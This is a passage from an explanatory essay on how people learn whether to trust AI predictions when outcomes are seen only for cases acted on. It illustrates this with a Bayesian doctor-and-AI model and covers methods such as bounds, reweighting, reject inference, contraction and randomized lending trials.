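3. If there is a biopsy, the doctor finds out whether the AI was right and updates b by Bayes' rule. If there isn't, b stays the same.

The doctor does what seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the AI, which rules out deliberate exploration.

Suppose the better AI would flag 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 10% of those who don't (its false positive rate). For the worse AI the figures are 70% and 30%, and for the doctor 80% and 20%. Suppose also that the doctor and the AI make unrelated mistakes, and that r equals the base rate. With these numbers, the doctor follows the AI whenever b is above 50% and otherwise relies on personal judgment. With other numbers, there can be a middle range of b in which the doctor uses both signals, ordering a biopsy either only when both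 are positive or whenever at least one is.

Each correct prediction multiplies the odds that the AI is the better one by 0.9/0.7, or 9/7, and each wrong prediction divides them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. One mistake therefore cancels about 4.4 correct predictions. The doctor's trust grows in the long run only if more than 81% of the checked predictions are correct (4.4 out of 5.4).

When the doctor relies on personal judgment, the biopsied patients include some the AI flagged and some it didn't, so the doctor checks both kinds of prediction. The better AI is right for 90% of these patients and the worse one for 70%, so the doctor's belief moves towards the truth.

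A doctor who follows the AI orders biopsies only for patients it flags, and never finds out about the patients it missed. The share of checked predictions that are correct is now just the AI's hit rate, which depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Hit rate, better AI | Doctor's belief about it in the long run | Hit rate, worse AI | Doctor's belief about it in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
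| 20% | 69% | Never settles | 37% | Settles on "worse" |
| 50% | 90% | Settles on "better" | 70% | Settles on "worse" |
| 80% | 97% | Settles on "better" | 90% | Settles on either |

### The two base rates where learning fails

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove two main theorems, each with its own threshold for the base rate. If the AI is better, the doctor eventually becomes certain of this when the base rate is above the first threshold, but wavers forever when the base rate is at or below it. If the AI is worse, the doctor eventually becomes certain either way. When the base rate is at or below the second threshold, the doctor concludes that the AI is worse, but when it is above that threshold, there is some chance that the doctor concludes that the AI is better.

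To find the thresholds, consider a doctor who is following the AI. Write α for the sensitivity of the AI the doctor actually has and f for its false positive rate, and use the subscripts B and W for the better and worse AI. The average change in the logarithm of the doctor's odds, per patient, is

p × α × log(α_B / α_W) + (1 − p) × f × log(f_B / f_W).

The first term is the trust gained from correct flags. The second, which is negative, is the trust lost to false alarms. With the numbers above, log(0.9/0.7) is 0.251 and log(0.1/0.3) is −1.099. The threshold is the base rate at which gains and losses are equal.

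For the better AI, α is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so

0.226p = 0.110(1 − p), which gives p = 0.33.

For the worse AI, α is 0.7 and f is 0.3, so

0.176p = 0.330(1 − p), which gives p = 0.65.

These are the base rates at which each AI's hit rate is exactly 81%. The doctor is in effect judging the AI by its hit rate.

At a base rate of 20%, the better AI correctly flags 180 of every 1,000 patients and raises 80 false alarms. A doctor who starts out 90% sure that it is better will become less than 50% sure after an average of about 15 biopsies. The doctor then relies on personal judgment again, sees that the AI is right for 90% of the biopsied patients, and starts to trust it again. This cycle never ends, even though the doctor would have done best to follow the AI throughout. De Véricourt and Gurkan's business school concludes, in *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, that people who regularly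 override an algorithm don't necessarily have an inherent mistrust of machines.

At a base rate of 80%, a doctor who trusts the worse AI sees nine out of ten biopsies confirm the disease, and so has no reason to stop trusting it. Out of every 1,000 patients, this AI misses 240 who have the disease, while the doctor alone would have missed 160. A sceptical colleague would also check predictions for patients the AI didn't flag, and would probably reach the correct conclusion. Two doctors with the same AI and the same kinds of patients could therefore disagree about it permanently.

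The model assumes that a doctor who knew the AI was better would let it decide every disagreement, and that one who knew it was worse would let it decide none. With the numbers above and a base rate of 20%, this requires r to be between about 13% and 30%. Because the results are purely mathematical, they show that sensible people could get stuck in these ways, but not how often they do.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider an AI that works best alongside the doctor. Suppose it raises few false alarms but misses many cases, so the doctor should order a biopsy if either of them finds signs of disease. The doctor may come to believe that the AI flags patients too readily, and order a biopsy only when both find signs. From then on, the AI has flagged every patient who gets a biopsy, and the doctor counts each one as more evidence that it flags a lot of patients. Below a certain base rate, the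 doctor is sure to end up with this false belief.

### What the patients without biopsies can add

The doctor in this model ignores every patient who doesn't have a biopsy. The doctor never sees those patients' outcomes but does know which of them the AI flagged, and how often an AI flags patients is evidence about its quality. At a base rate of 20%, the better AI flags 26% of all patients and the worse one flags 38%, so a doctor who knew these rates could tell the two apart by counting flags.

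A full Bayesian would use this information. After each patient who doesn't have a biopsy, this doctor multiplies the odds that the AI is better by an additional term:

P(both signals | better AI) / P(both signals | worse AI).

For example, suppose 20% of patients have the disease. The doctor and the AI would both find no signs of it in 58% of patients if the AI is better, and in 46% if it is worse. Each such patient raises the odds that the AI is better by a factor of 0.58/0.46, or 1.26. Cases where the doctor suspects disease and the AI doesn't flag the patient have a probability of 16% either way, so they don't change the odds.

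This is enough to reverse the result. Over 1,000 patients, a doctor who follows the better AI can expect the biopsies to lower the log odds by 43, but the patients without biopsies would raise them by 134. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who uses the additional term always learns the truth in the end, for either kind of AI and at any base rate.

Giving these patients only part of the weight they deserve can also be enough. In the same example, a doctor who gives them more than 32% of that weight (43/134) comes to trust the better AI. At a base rate of 80%, the doctor has to give them at least 43% to rule out lasting trust in the worse AI. Lasting mistakes therefore require people to neglect most of the information in the cases they didn't act on, which seems possible given how badly people handle such cases in experiments.

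The additional term also requires the doctor to know the base rate, which a lender usually doesn't know. The second lender's AI approves 68% of the applicants who would repay (500 of 740) and 38% of those who would default (100 of 260), so it is slightly worse than the worse AI in the model, which has rates of 70% and 30%. But 83% of its loans are repaid, which is above the 81% needed to build trust. If the manager considers only the loans when judging whether this is the worse AI or the better one, which has rates of 90% and 10%, the odds in favour of the better AI go up by a factor of about seven million after 600 loans.

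If the manager knew that 74% of all applicants would repay, she could correct this mistake by looking at the number of approvals. The better AI would have approved about 692 of the 1,000 applicants and the worse one about 596. The lender's AI approved 600, which is close to the worse AI's figure. Without the base rate, the numbers of approvals and repayments may not be enough to tell the two AIs apart. The better AI with a base rate of 70% and the worse AI with a base rate of 90% would both approve 660 applicants, of whom 630 would repay. A lender with no loan officers would have the same records in both cases.

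### When distrust lasts and when overtrust does

In the basic version of de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, distrust of a better AI never becomes permanent, because the doctor keeps getting evidence about it from biopsies ordered for other reasons. Distrust could become permanent if people stopped collecting that evidence, as in the original hot stove problem. For example, a hospital might switch the AI off, or doctors might stop looking at its predictions before they order biopsies.

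Distrust can also last if people give too much weight to the AI's mistakes. With the numbers used here, if the doctor counts each mistake as more than 2.06 times as serious as it is, trust in the better AI falls even while the doctor relies on personal judgment and the AI is right 90% of the time. Overweighting mistakes offers some protection against overtrust. At a base rate of 80%, a factor of 2.14 or more rules out permanent trust in the worse AI, but a factor that high also makes permanent distrust of the better one possible, so no single factor prevents both errors.

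Overtrust is most likely to last when positive cases are common, people see outcomes only for cases the AI recommended, and they pay little attention to the cases it didn't recommend. A lender whose applicants would mostly repay is more at risk of lasting overtrust than a hospital screening for a rare cancer, where wavering trust is the more likely problem.

An opinion may also last because people don't revise it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how corrective feedback about an AI repeatedly failed to change people's reported beliefs. Early feedback may have anchored their later judgments, or they may have grown tired of answering the same question. People's reports can also differ from their behavior. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, after a series of AI errors ended, people's performance with the AI and their reported reliance on it recovered, but their reported trust did not.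 How people use an AI is therefore better evidence of lasting distrust than a survey about trust.

| Pattern | When to expect it | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting distrust | A bad start makes people stop testing the AI, or they give its mistakes too much weight | Use falls after a few early failures and stays low. The people with the lowest opinions have seen the fewest outcomes. |
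| Wavering | The AI is better than its users, but positive cases are rare | Overrides become more common after false alarms and less common later, with no change in the AI. |
| Lasting overtrust | Positive cases are common, and outcomes come only from cases the AI recommended | There are almost no overrides and no outcomes for cases the AI advised against. The hit rate is little higher than a plausible base rate. |

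These signs can have other explanations. People who gave up on an AI early may have had cases it was bad at, and overrides may be rare because the AI is good. To check for lasting distrust, the observer can compare people whose first few cases happened to go badly with people whose first few went well, as long as both groups had the same AI and similar cases. If the first group still uses it much less a year later, bad luck at the start is a likely reason. To check for overtrust, the observer can compare branches or hospitals that have the same AI and similar cases. If some have settled on following it and others on ignoring it, at least one group is probably wrong, and the ones that ignore it will have outcomes for some of the cases it advised against.

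## Estimating what the missing outcomes would have shown

Someone who doubts their impression of a score can use the existing records to estimate how the unseen cases would have turned out. This requires no new loans or biopsies, but it does require an assumption about those cases, because the records are consistent with many different outcomes. A weak assumption gives a wide range that probably contains the truth, while a strong one gives a single figure that can be far off if the assumption is false.

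### Bounds

The most cautious method is to make no assumptions about the missing outcomes. The analyst calculates the result twice, first as if all the missing outcomes were bad and then as if all were good, and reports the range. The economist Charles Manski laid the foundations of this approach from 1989 onwards. Elmer and colleagues' range of 26% to 86% for recovery after cardiac arrest is an example.

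The lender that approves on the score alone made 600 loans, and 500 borrowers repaid. If it had lent to all 1,000 applicants, the repayment rate would have been between 50%, if none of the 400 it rejected had repaid, and 90%, if all of them had.

One modest assumption narrows this. Suppose no rejected band would repay at a higher rate than the worst approved band, which repaid at 70%. Then at most 280 of the 400 would have repaid, and the upper limit falls to 78%. The same two steps work for the other measures:

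| | No assumption | No rejected band beats the worst approved band | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment among all applicants | 50–90% | 50–78% | 74% |
| ECE | 0–0.30 | 0–0.20 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.37–0.93 | 0.64–0.93 | 0.70 |

If the assumption holds, the lender knows that the score ranks applicants at least moderately well, but still can't tell whether the scores are calibrated. Without the assumption, the lender can't rule out that the score ranks applicants worse than guessing would.

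A wide range can settle a decision if all of it falls on one side of the break-even point. Here the 0.40 band could repay at any rate up to 70%, and the lender breaks even at 60%, so the range doesn't settle whether to lend to that band. But if the worst approved band had repaid at only 55%, the same assumption would have ruled out lending to anyone in a lower band.

The lender's evidence for the assumption is that approved applicants with lower scores repaid less often, but that pattern may not continue below the threshold. For example, the AI might give people with no credit history the lowest scores because it has little data on them, and many of them might be reliable. With the worthless score from earlier, the approved bands repay at 74%, so the assumption puts the upper limit on the repayment rate for all applicants at 74%, which is also the true rate. If the rejected applicants had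 repaid at even a slightly higher rate than the approved ones, the true rate would have been above the range.

Chance also adds uncertainty. If 140 of 200 people repay, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%, which would raise the upper limit in the main example from 78% to about 80%.

### Limiting how different the unseen cases can be

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a limit on how far the unseen outcomes may differ from the seen ones, then repeats the calculation with looser limits to see how much the answer depends on that assumption.

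Mansouri puts the limit on the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among cases with the same recorded data, the odds of a positive outcome in the unseen cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in the seen ones. If a share p of the seen cases turned out positive, the share among the unseen cases is then between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

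For example, if half the seen cases were positive and Γ is 2, between a third and two thirds of the unseen cases would be positive. Setting Γ to 1 assumes no difference between seen and unseen cases, and a very large Γ gives the same bounds as making no assumption.

In the earlier example, the AI scored 200 applicants at 0.85. An officer interviewed them all and approved 100, of whom 85 repaid. If the officer chose at least as well as random selection would have, at most 85% of the 100 declined applicants would have repaid, so only the lower limit on their repayment rate matters.

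| Γ | Repayment among the 100 declined | Repayment in the whole band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 74–85% | 79–85% |
| 3 | 65–85% | 75–85% |
| 5 | 53–85% | 69–85% |
| No limit | 0–85% | 42.5–85% |
| Truth | 55% | 70% |

The range includes the true rate only if Γ is at least 4.6. An analyst who set Γ to 2, thinking that was generous, would confidently report a range that excludes the true rate.

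An evaluator can't determine the right Γ from the records, however many there are. In simulations of a measure of a model's worst errors, Mansouri raised the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000. The average width of the reported range fell from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part caused by the missing outcomes stayed at 0.095.

It is often easier to ask how different the unseen cases would have to be to change a decision. In the 0.85 band, 15% of the approved applicants defaulted, and the lender breaks even when 40% do. Lending to the applicants the officer declined would therefore lose money if they defaulted more than about 2.7 times as often as those the officer approved. A manager who can't put a number on Γ may still have a view on whether an interview can separate people that well. In this case the interview could, since the declined applicants would have defaulted three times as often as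 the approved ones.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the ratio of the rates instead of the ratio of the odds. The limit depends on the scale, since the officer's band needs a limit of 4.6 on the odds but only 3 on default rates. Their data covered 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months.

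One study built a credit score from the loans that were made and estimated its AUROC for all applicants. If applicants without a loan would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same recorded data, the AUROC was 0.637. If they might have defaulted up to one and a half times as often, it was between 0.575 and 0.705.

Among applicants who received loans, the score was less accurate for those with below-average incomes (mean squared error 0.169) than for the rest (0.136). That difference could disappear only if applicants without a loan might default at least 1.69 times as often as similar borrowers. These errors are oddly large, since predicting a 2% risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.02 on loans like these, so the figures are best read as an illustration of the method.

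Their limits also assume that applicants without a loan were never safer than similar borrowers. But some of them had turned the bank down, perhaps for a better deal from a competitor, and such people may well be safer. Anyone using this method should therefore ask who made the choice at each stage, as well as what the lender knew.

The choice of limit can affect who gets credit. Rambachan and colleagues also built a cautious score, which assumed that applicants without a loan might default up to twice as often as similar borrowers. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching to the cautious score would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

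Mansouri tested the approach on Lending Club loans whose repayment was known. He hid more than half of the outcomes in a way that depended on the outcomes themselves and matched a Γ of 3. He then used the rest to compare three models by their worst errors. With Γ set to 1, the method picked a winner in all 120 comparisons and was wrong in 16. With Γ set to 3, and counting only the worst 5% of errors, it picked the right winner in 37 of 60 comparisons and left the other 23 undecided.

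Even with Γ set to its correct value of 3, the ranges contained the true value in only 11 to 14 of 20 trials for each model. After Mansouri widened them to allow for sampling error, they contained it in 19 or 20. The unwidened ranges never contained it at any Γ below 2 that he tried. The test was also favourable, because a real lender wouldn't know the correct Γ.

Data from other sources can help set the limit. Rambachan and colleagues describe using a proxy, a related outcome that the analyst can see for everyone, such as whether a rejected applicant kept up payments on a credit card. Suppose 60% of the 200 applicants scored 0.40 kept up their card payments, and the card record matched the loan outcome for 90% of the lender's own borrowers. If the match is equally good among rejected applicants, the two rates can differ by at most 10 points, so between 50% and 70% of the band would have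 repaid the loan. The true figure is 65%. The method fails if the match is worse among rejected applicants, for example because people short of money pay the card first and the loan last. It also can't be used for applicants who have no card.

### Reweighting and imputation

Two other methods give a single figure instead of a range. Imputation fills in each unseen outcome using seen cases that resemble it. Reweighting uses only the seen cases and weights each one by one divided by the probability that a case like it was acted on, so that it also represents similar unseen cases.

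For example, suppose 200 applicants have the same score, and the officers choose among them using only the type of employment, which is in the data.

| Employment | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Weight per loan | Estimated to repay, of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 100 | 80 | 72 (90%) | 1.25 | 90 |
| Self-employed | 100 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 82 (82%) | | 140 (70%) |

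The visible repayment rate is 82% because the officers mostly approved salaried applicants, who repay more often. Reweighting lowers the estimate to 70%, and imputation gives the same result here. Among applicants without a loan, an estimated 18 of the 20 salaried and 40 of the 80 self-employed would have repaid. Adding these 58 to the 82 who did repay gives 140 of 200 applicants, or 70%.

The estimate is more fragile than it looks because each self-employed borrower counts for five people. One more default among those 20 loans would lower the figure for the whole band by 2.5 points.

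Both methods require that, among cases with the same recorded data, the decision to act was unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of being acted on. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* relies on the same two conditions for its single-number estimates.

Private information breaks the first condition. In the 0.85 band, the officer approved half of the 200 applicants based on an interview that isn't recorded in the data. All 200 look alike to the analyst, so each approved loan gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is 170 out of 200, or 85%. This is the same as the visible rate, but the true rate is 70%.

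A strict threshold breaks the second condition. The lender that approves on the score alone gave people scored 0.40 no chance of a loan, so their weight would be one divided by zero. A program that imputes outcomes will still extend the pattern it found among borrowers to the rejected bands. It will estimate that 60% of all applicants would repay, the same figure the manager got by assuming that the low scores were accurate too. The true figure is 74%. The output may include no warning that the lower half of the pattern is a guess.

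*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition is rarely reasonable when decisions determine which outcomes people see. Some cases look so clear that experts always make the same decision, and if that decision hides the outcome, no such case enters the data.

Lending Club had a large group like this. Of the 390,644 applications from 2012 that Mansouri studied, 180,903 had a recorded credit score below the company's minimum of 660, and none led to a loan. To include all applicants, he had to extend a model of borrowers' repayment to people unlike any borrower. Of the three models he compared, the one that gave extra weight to defaults had the smallest errors in its worst 5% of cases on actual loans, but the largest when all applicants were included. Nobody knows whether the result for all applicants is right, because nearly half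 of them had no comparable borrowers.

Reweighting is more credible when the decision makers had little private information. Li and colleagues used it for the Fortune 500 firm, where recruiters worked from largely the same résumés as the researchers. They estimated that 32% of the applicants chosen by a conventional machine learning model would have been hired after an interview, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose. They also found that strict recruiters chose no better applicants than lenient ones, which supports the assumption that the recruiters had little private information. Few lenders or courts have run a similar check.

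### Reject inference in credit scoring

In lending, estimating the outcomes of applicants who were turned down is called reject inference. Lenders use it both to train a new credit score and to check an old one.

The crudest version estimates the default rate among rejected applicants by multiplying the rate among borrowers by a fixed factor. For the lender that approves on the score alone, 16.7% of borrowers defaulted. If the lender assumes that its 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted twice as often, it will estimate that 267 of them would have repaid. Its estimate of the repayment rate for all applicants will then be 77%, close to the true 74%.

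But the same factor is too low for the first lender, which also used loan officers. Its borrowers defaulted 20% of the time, so a factor of 2 implies that 40% of its 700 rejected applicants would default and that 66% of all applicants would repay. The true repayment rate is 40%. Together, the score and the officers had screened out much worse risks, and the right factor was nearly 4. A lender that screens well needs a higher factor than one that screens badly, so to choose the factor it must already know how well it screens, which is what it is trying to find out.

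Another version fills in the missing outcomes with the score's own predictions. This is reasonable for some purposes but useless for checking the score, because it assumes the predictions are right. In the main example, the ECE over all 1,000 applicants comes out as zero and the AUROC as 0.85, when the true values are 0.14 and 0.70.

Checking any of these methods requires data from a lender that has made some loans regardless of risk, such as Monedo, the small-loan company that Kozodoi and colleagues studied. Monedo's random loans imply that loans to the applicants it normally rejected would have gone bad 1.9 to 2.2 times as often as its ordinary loans, so doubling the ordinary rate would have worked there. But a lender with random loans doesn't need the factor, because it can estimate the rate for rejected applicants from those loans.

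Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test more refined methods, including one that fills in outcomes only for selected rejected applicants. They concluded that reject inference has modest potential to improve a credit score, and that lenders have more to gain from correcting how they evaluate it. This is somewhat encouraging for judging an AI's confidence scores, which is also a matter of evaluation, but filling in outcomes from recorded data would be harder to justify at a lender whose officers have private information.

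### What differences between decision makers reveal

When officers or judges have private information, differences in how lenient they are can replace an assumption about what they knew. If cases are assigned at random, each officer or judge sees the same mix of people on average, but a lenient one acts on more of them and so reveals outcomes that a strict one would have left unseen.

Contraction, the method proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses this to compare a model with human decision makers. Suppose a lenient loan officer and a strict one each get 100 applicants at random. The lenient officer approves 80, of whom 16 default. The strict one approves 60, of whom 9 default. The lender wants to know whether using the score to choose 60 applicants would lead to fewer than 9 defaults.

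1. Take the 80 applicants the lenient officer approved, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Rank them by score.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring 20, which leaves 60 loans, as many as the strict officer made.
4. Count the defaults among the 60. Suppose there are 6, because 10 of the 20 people removed had defaulted.
5. Compare this with the strict officer's 9.

The lender only took away loans that had been made, which is where the method gets its name, so it didn't have to guess any outcomes. With real data, it would need far more than 100 applicants per officer. At that size, a gap of 6 defaults against 9 could easily be luck. The same difference in rates would start to stand out from chance only with about 600 applicants per officer.

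The result applies when the lenient officer first refuses 20 people and the score then refuses 20 more. It doesn't show what would happen if the score alone chose 60 people from the original 100. Suppose 12 of the 60 highest scorers were people the lenient officer had refused, and 4 of the other 48 defaulted. Approving those 60 would have led to between 4 and 16 defaults, which could be better or worse than the strict officer's 9. The less the score and the lenient officer agree about whom to refuse, the less we can learn from contraction about the score on its own.

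### The bail studies

The best-known application is to American bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm, using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

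Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and report that the same gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These findings address the objection that the judges may have done worse than the algorithm because they had other goals, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial disparities.

A harder problem is that both headline figures depend on people the judges jailed. To cut crime without jailing more people, a court has to release some defendants it would have detained, and nobody saw what those defendants would have done. Contraction can't supply their outcomes because it only removes people from the group that was released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ran a sensitivity analysis, varying their assumptions about how much more often detained defendants would have missed court than released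 ones. The comparison in which an algorithm jails additional defendants from a lenient judge's caseload rests on firmer evidence than the one in which it releases people judges had jailed.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) also studied bail, but they wanted to know whether an algorithm treats Black and white defendants differently when they have the same potential for misconduct. For this they needed the rate of misconduct in each group if all defendants were released, including those who were jailed. They estimated it by looking at how misconduct changes from strict judges to lenient ones and extending the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

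In the loan example, 51 of the strict officer's 60 borrowers repaid, as did 64 of the lenient officer's 80, so approving 20 more applicants added 13 repayments. If the remaining 20 applicants would repay at that same rate, 77 of every 100 applicants would repay. If instead the share of approved loans repaid keeps falling in a straight line as officers approve more people, from 85% to 80% to 75%, the estimate is 75. The two estimates are close because the lenient officer already approves 80% of applicants. If the most lenient officer approved only 30%, the estimate would depend mainly on the assumed shape of the line.

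An analyst who doesn't want to rely on a trend can instead combine the officers' records to tighten the bounds. The lenient officer's record puts the repayment rate between 64%, if none of the 20 refused applicants would have repaid, and 84%, if all of them would. The strict officer's record puts it between 51% and 91%. Both officers see the same mix of applicants, so the rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 64% to 84%. A third officer who made only 70 loans, 67 of which were repaid, would raise the lower limit to 67%. This works best with a few officers who have each handled many cases, because with dozens who have each handled a few, the highest lower limit will partly reflect luck and the range will come out too narrow.

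*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision makers to train models. It tested two versions of this method in experiments where all outcomes were available for comparison. The version that estimated ranges consistently did better than training on the visible cases, with or without reweighting, and came close to a model trained on every outcome. The version that estimated single values was competitive but less robust, and did worse where the condition it needed didn't hold.

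These methods can also show whether private information improves decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have. This suggests that analysts shouldn't assume an override reflects knowledge the algorithm lacked. The finding doesn't make reweighting safe, because a judge can be less accurate than the algorithm and still know something about the defendant that isn't in the data.

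### When differences in leniency don't help

This comparison depends on applicants being assigned to officers at random, or nearly so. If the branch manager sends difficult applicants to the most experienced officer, that officer will look strict and have many defaults, and the comparison will be wrong however much data the lender collects. The lender can check for uneven assignment by comparing the average scores and incomes of each officer's applicants, though the caseloads could still differ in ways the data don't record.

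The officers must also affect the outcome only by approving or refusing. If the lenient officer also offers larger loans, some of the 16 defaults may be due to the size of the loans rather than to the borrowers. The same problem arises when judges set different conditions for release.

Most importantly, these comparisons supply no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient decision maker would refuse. The first lender's officers saw only applicants who scored above 0.60, so comparing the officers could help with the 200 applicants they declined but not with the 500 they never saw. Even if the lender learned that 60 of those 200 would have repaid, bringing the number of applicants known to have repaid or who would have to 300, the repayment rate among all 1,000 could still be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The lender that approves on the score alone has no officers to compare, so it can't use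 these methods.

### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends largely on the answers to the three questions about how outcomes become known. A record that mixes several kinds of decision needs a separate method for each, as with the first lender's two groups of rejected applicants.

| Who decided which cases got the action? | Does acting change the outcome? | Method | What it can't supply |
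|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | No | Use the visible rates where the score led to action, and bounds elsewhere | A single figure for cases below the threshold |
| People using only recorded facts | No | Reweighting or imputation | Outcomes for kinds of case that never got the action |
| People with private information who got cases at random and differ in leniency | No | Contraction to compare the score with people, and bounds from each person's record to estimate the base rate | Outcomes for cases that even the most lenient person refused |
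| People with private information, without random assignment | No | Sensitivity analysis, including how different the unseen cases would have to be to change the decision | The right limit |
| Any of these | Yes | Choose the outcome the score is meant to predict, with or without the action. Count cases that show only the other outcome as unseen, then use the row that fits. | Both outcomes for the same case |

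## Obtaining outcomes for cases that would not be acted on

The direct way to test an assumption about cases that would not be acted on is to get outcomes for some of them, either by acting on a small random sample or by learning their outcomes some other way.

### Lending to a random few of the rejected

The lender that approves on the score alone rejected 400 of its 1,000 applicants, 200 with a score of 0.40 and 200 with a score of 0.10. According to the scores, 100 of the 400 (25%) would have repaid. Suppose the lender draws 20 names from each band by lottery and lends to all 40. On average, 13 of the 20 from the 0.40 band and 11 of the 20 from the 0.10 band will repay, for a total of 24 out of 40, or 60%.

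With n loans and a repayment rate of p, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 24 out of 40, this gives about 15 percentage points either way, so the true repayment rate is probably between 45% and 75%. That is enough to refute the 25%. If the scores had been right, the chance of 24 or more of the 40 repaying would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

The lender should expect 16 defaults in the trial, but it would still break even. Each default costs it 1.5 and each repaid loan earns it 1, so it would lose 24 on the 16 defaults and earn 24 on the 24 repaid loans. If the scores had been right, 10 people would have repaid and 30 defaulted, for a loss of 35, or a tenth of the 350 the lender earns from its ordinary loans. The lender can't know in advance which will happen, so it should budget for a loss of 35.

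Forty loans are too few to show whether the 0.40 band would clear the lender's break-even repayment rate of 60%. Borrowers repaid 13 of the 20 loans in that band, or 65%, with an interval of about 21 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 350 loans, more than the whole band contains. Rare outcomes also need larger samples. If 2% of a hospital's low-scoring patients have a disease, the hospital must test about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one case.

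The lottery also works when decisions draw on private information, provided no one can override its selections. In the band scored 0.85, an officer declined 100 applicants, of whom 55 would have repaid. Lending to a random 20 of them would produce about 11 repayments and reveal the error in the score that had been hidden by selection through interviews. If the officer could veto the applicants who looked worst, the sample would have the same flaw as the original record.

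### Weighting the sampled cases

Each rejected applicant had a one in ten chance of being drawn, so each lottery loan gets a weight of 10. The lender must record that chance at the time of the draw.

| Score | Loans | Repaid | Weight per loan | Estimated to repay, of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 360 | 1 | 360 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 1 | 140 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 110 |
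| Total | 640 | 524 | | 740 (74%) |

Weighting each band by its share of applicants gives the true ECE of 0.14. An analyst who pooled the 640 loans without these weights would report a repayment rate of 82% and an ECE of 0.02, almost as misleading as the original record.

Real samples will differ from the expected numbers by chance. The interval for the overall repayment rate is about 68% to 80%, compared with 50% to 90% before the trial. The ECE is harder to interpret because it counts chance gaps between score and outcome as error in either direction. With 20 loans in each rejected band, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of about 0.03 on average from those two bands alone.

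With 1,967 random loans, Monedo could estimate the overall bad rate, 66%, to within about 2 points. These loans were expensive, because about 530 more of them went bad than would have at the 39% bad rate of its ordinary loans. Kozodoi and colleagues name only one earlier group of credit researchers with similar data, so either few lenders run such trials or few share the results.

### What the trial does to borrowers

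A trial that costs the lender nothing can still hurt borrowers. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a model in which repaying a loan raises a person's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and rejection can leave it unchanged. If repayment adds 10 points and default subtracts 20, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would lose 2 points on average. Only applicants with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying would gain points on average.

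The model leaves out the value of what the borrower does with the money, which may be worth more than 2 points on a credit score. The lender can also reduce the harm by making the loans smaller or not reporting defaults from the trial to credit bureaus. But people may repay differently when a default has milder consequences, so gentler terms make the results less informative about ordinary loans.

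Rejection does harm as well. The lender turned away 240 people who would have repaid, and its accounts don't record this as a cost. Knowles and colleagues argue that people whom a system wrongly marks as untrustworthy may become resentful or demoralised, and have fewer chances to show that they can be trusted. These harms don't justify lending to somebody who will probably default, but they do mean that the lender can't assume that leaving its policy unchanged is harmless.

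Some people will also object to the lottery because two applicants with the same score can get different answers by luck. But if the trial only adds loans, nobody's chance of approval falls, and everyone in a band has the same chance of being drawn. The objection is stronger where places are limited, as with job interviews, because giving one person a place by lottery takes it from somebody else.

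### Where to sample

Sampling all the rejected bands gives the best evidence about calibration, but lenders usually prefer to stay near the threshold, where they expect fewer losses. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial near the threshold, in which a South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly selected applications that it had narrowly rejected. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, the sample was 787 rejected applicants and excluded anyone a loan officer had found egregiously uncreditworthy.

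J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports that the extra loans were profitable, though much less so than loans to more creditworthy applicants. It also reports that perceived stress increased, so the lender's profit doesn't show whether the borrowers were better off. For the lender, the profit is good evidence that its threshold was too strict, but that evidence doesn't cover the applicants whom the officers had ruled out.

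The running example has the same limit. If the lender sampled only the 0.40 band, and enough of it to learn its repayment rate exactly, it would find the 25-point error there. It would learn nothing about the 0.10 band, where the error is 45 points, and the ECE over all applicants could still be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23. This uncertainty may not matter to a lender deciding only whether to lower its threshold a little, since the 0.10 band would lose money anyway, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the low scores for another purpose, such as setting interest rates.

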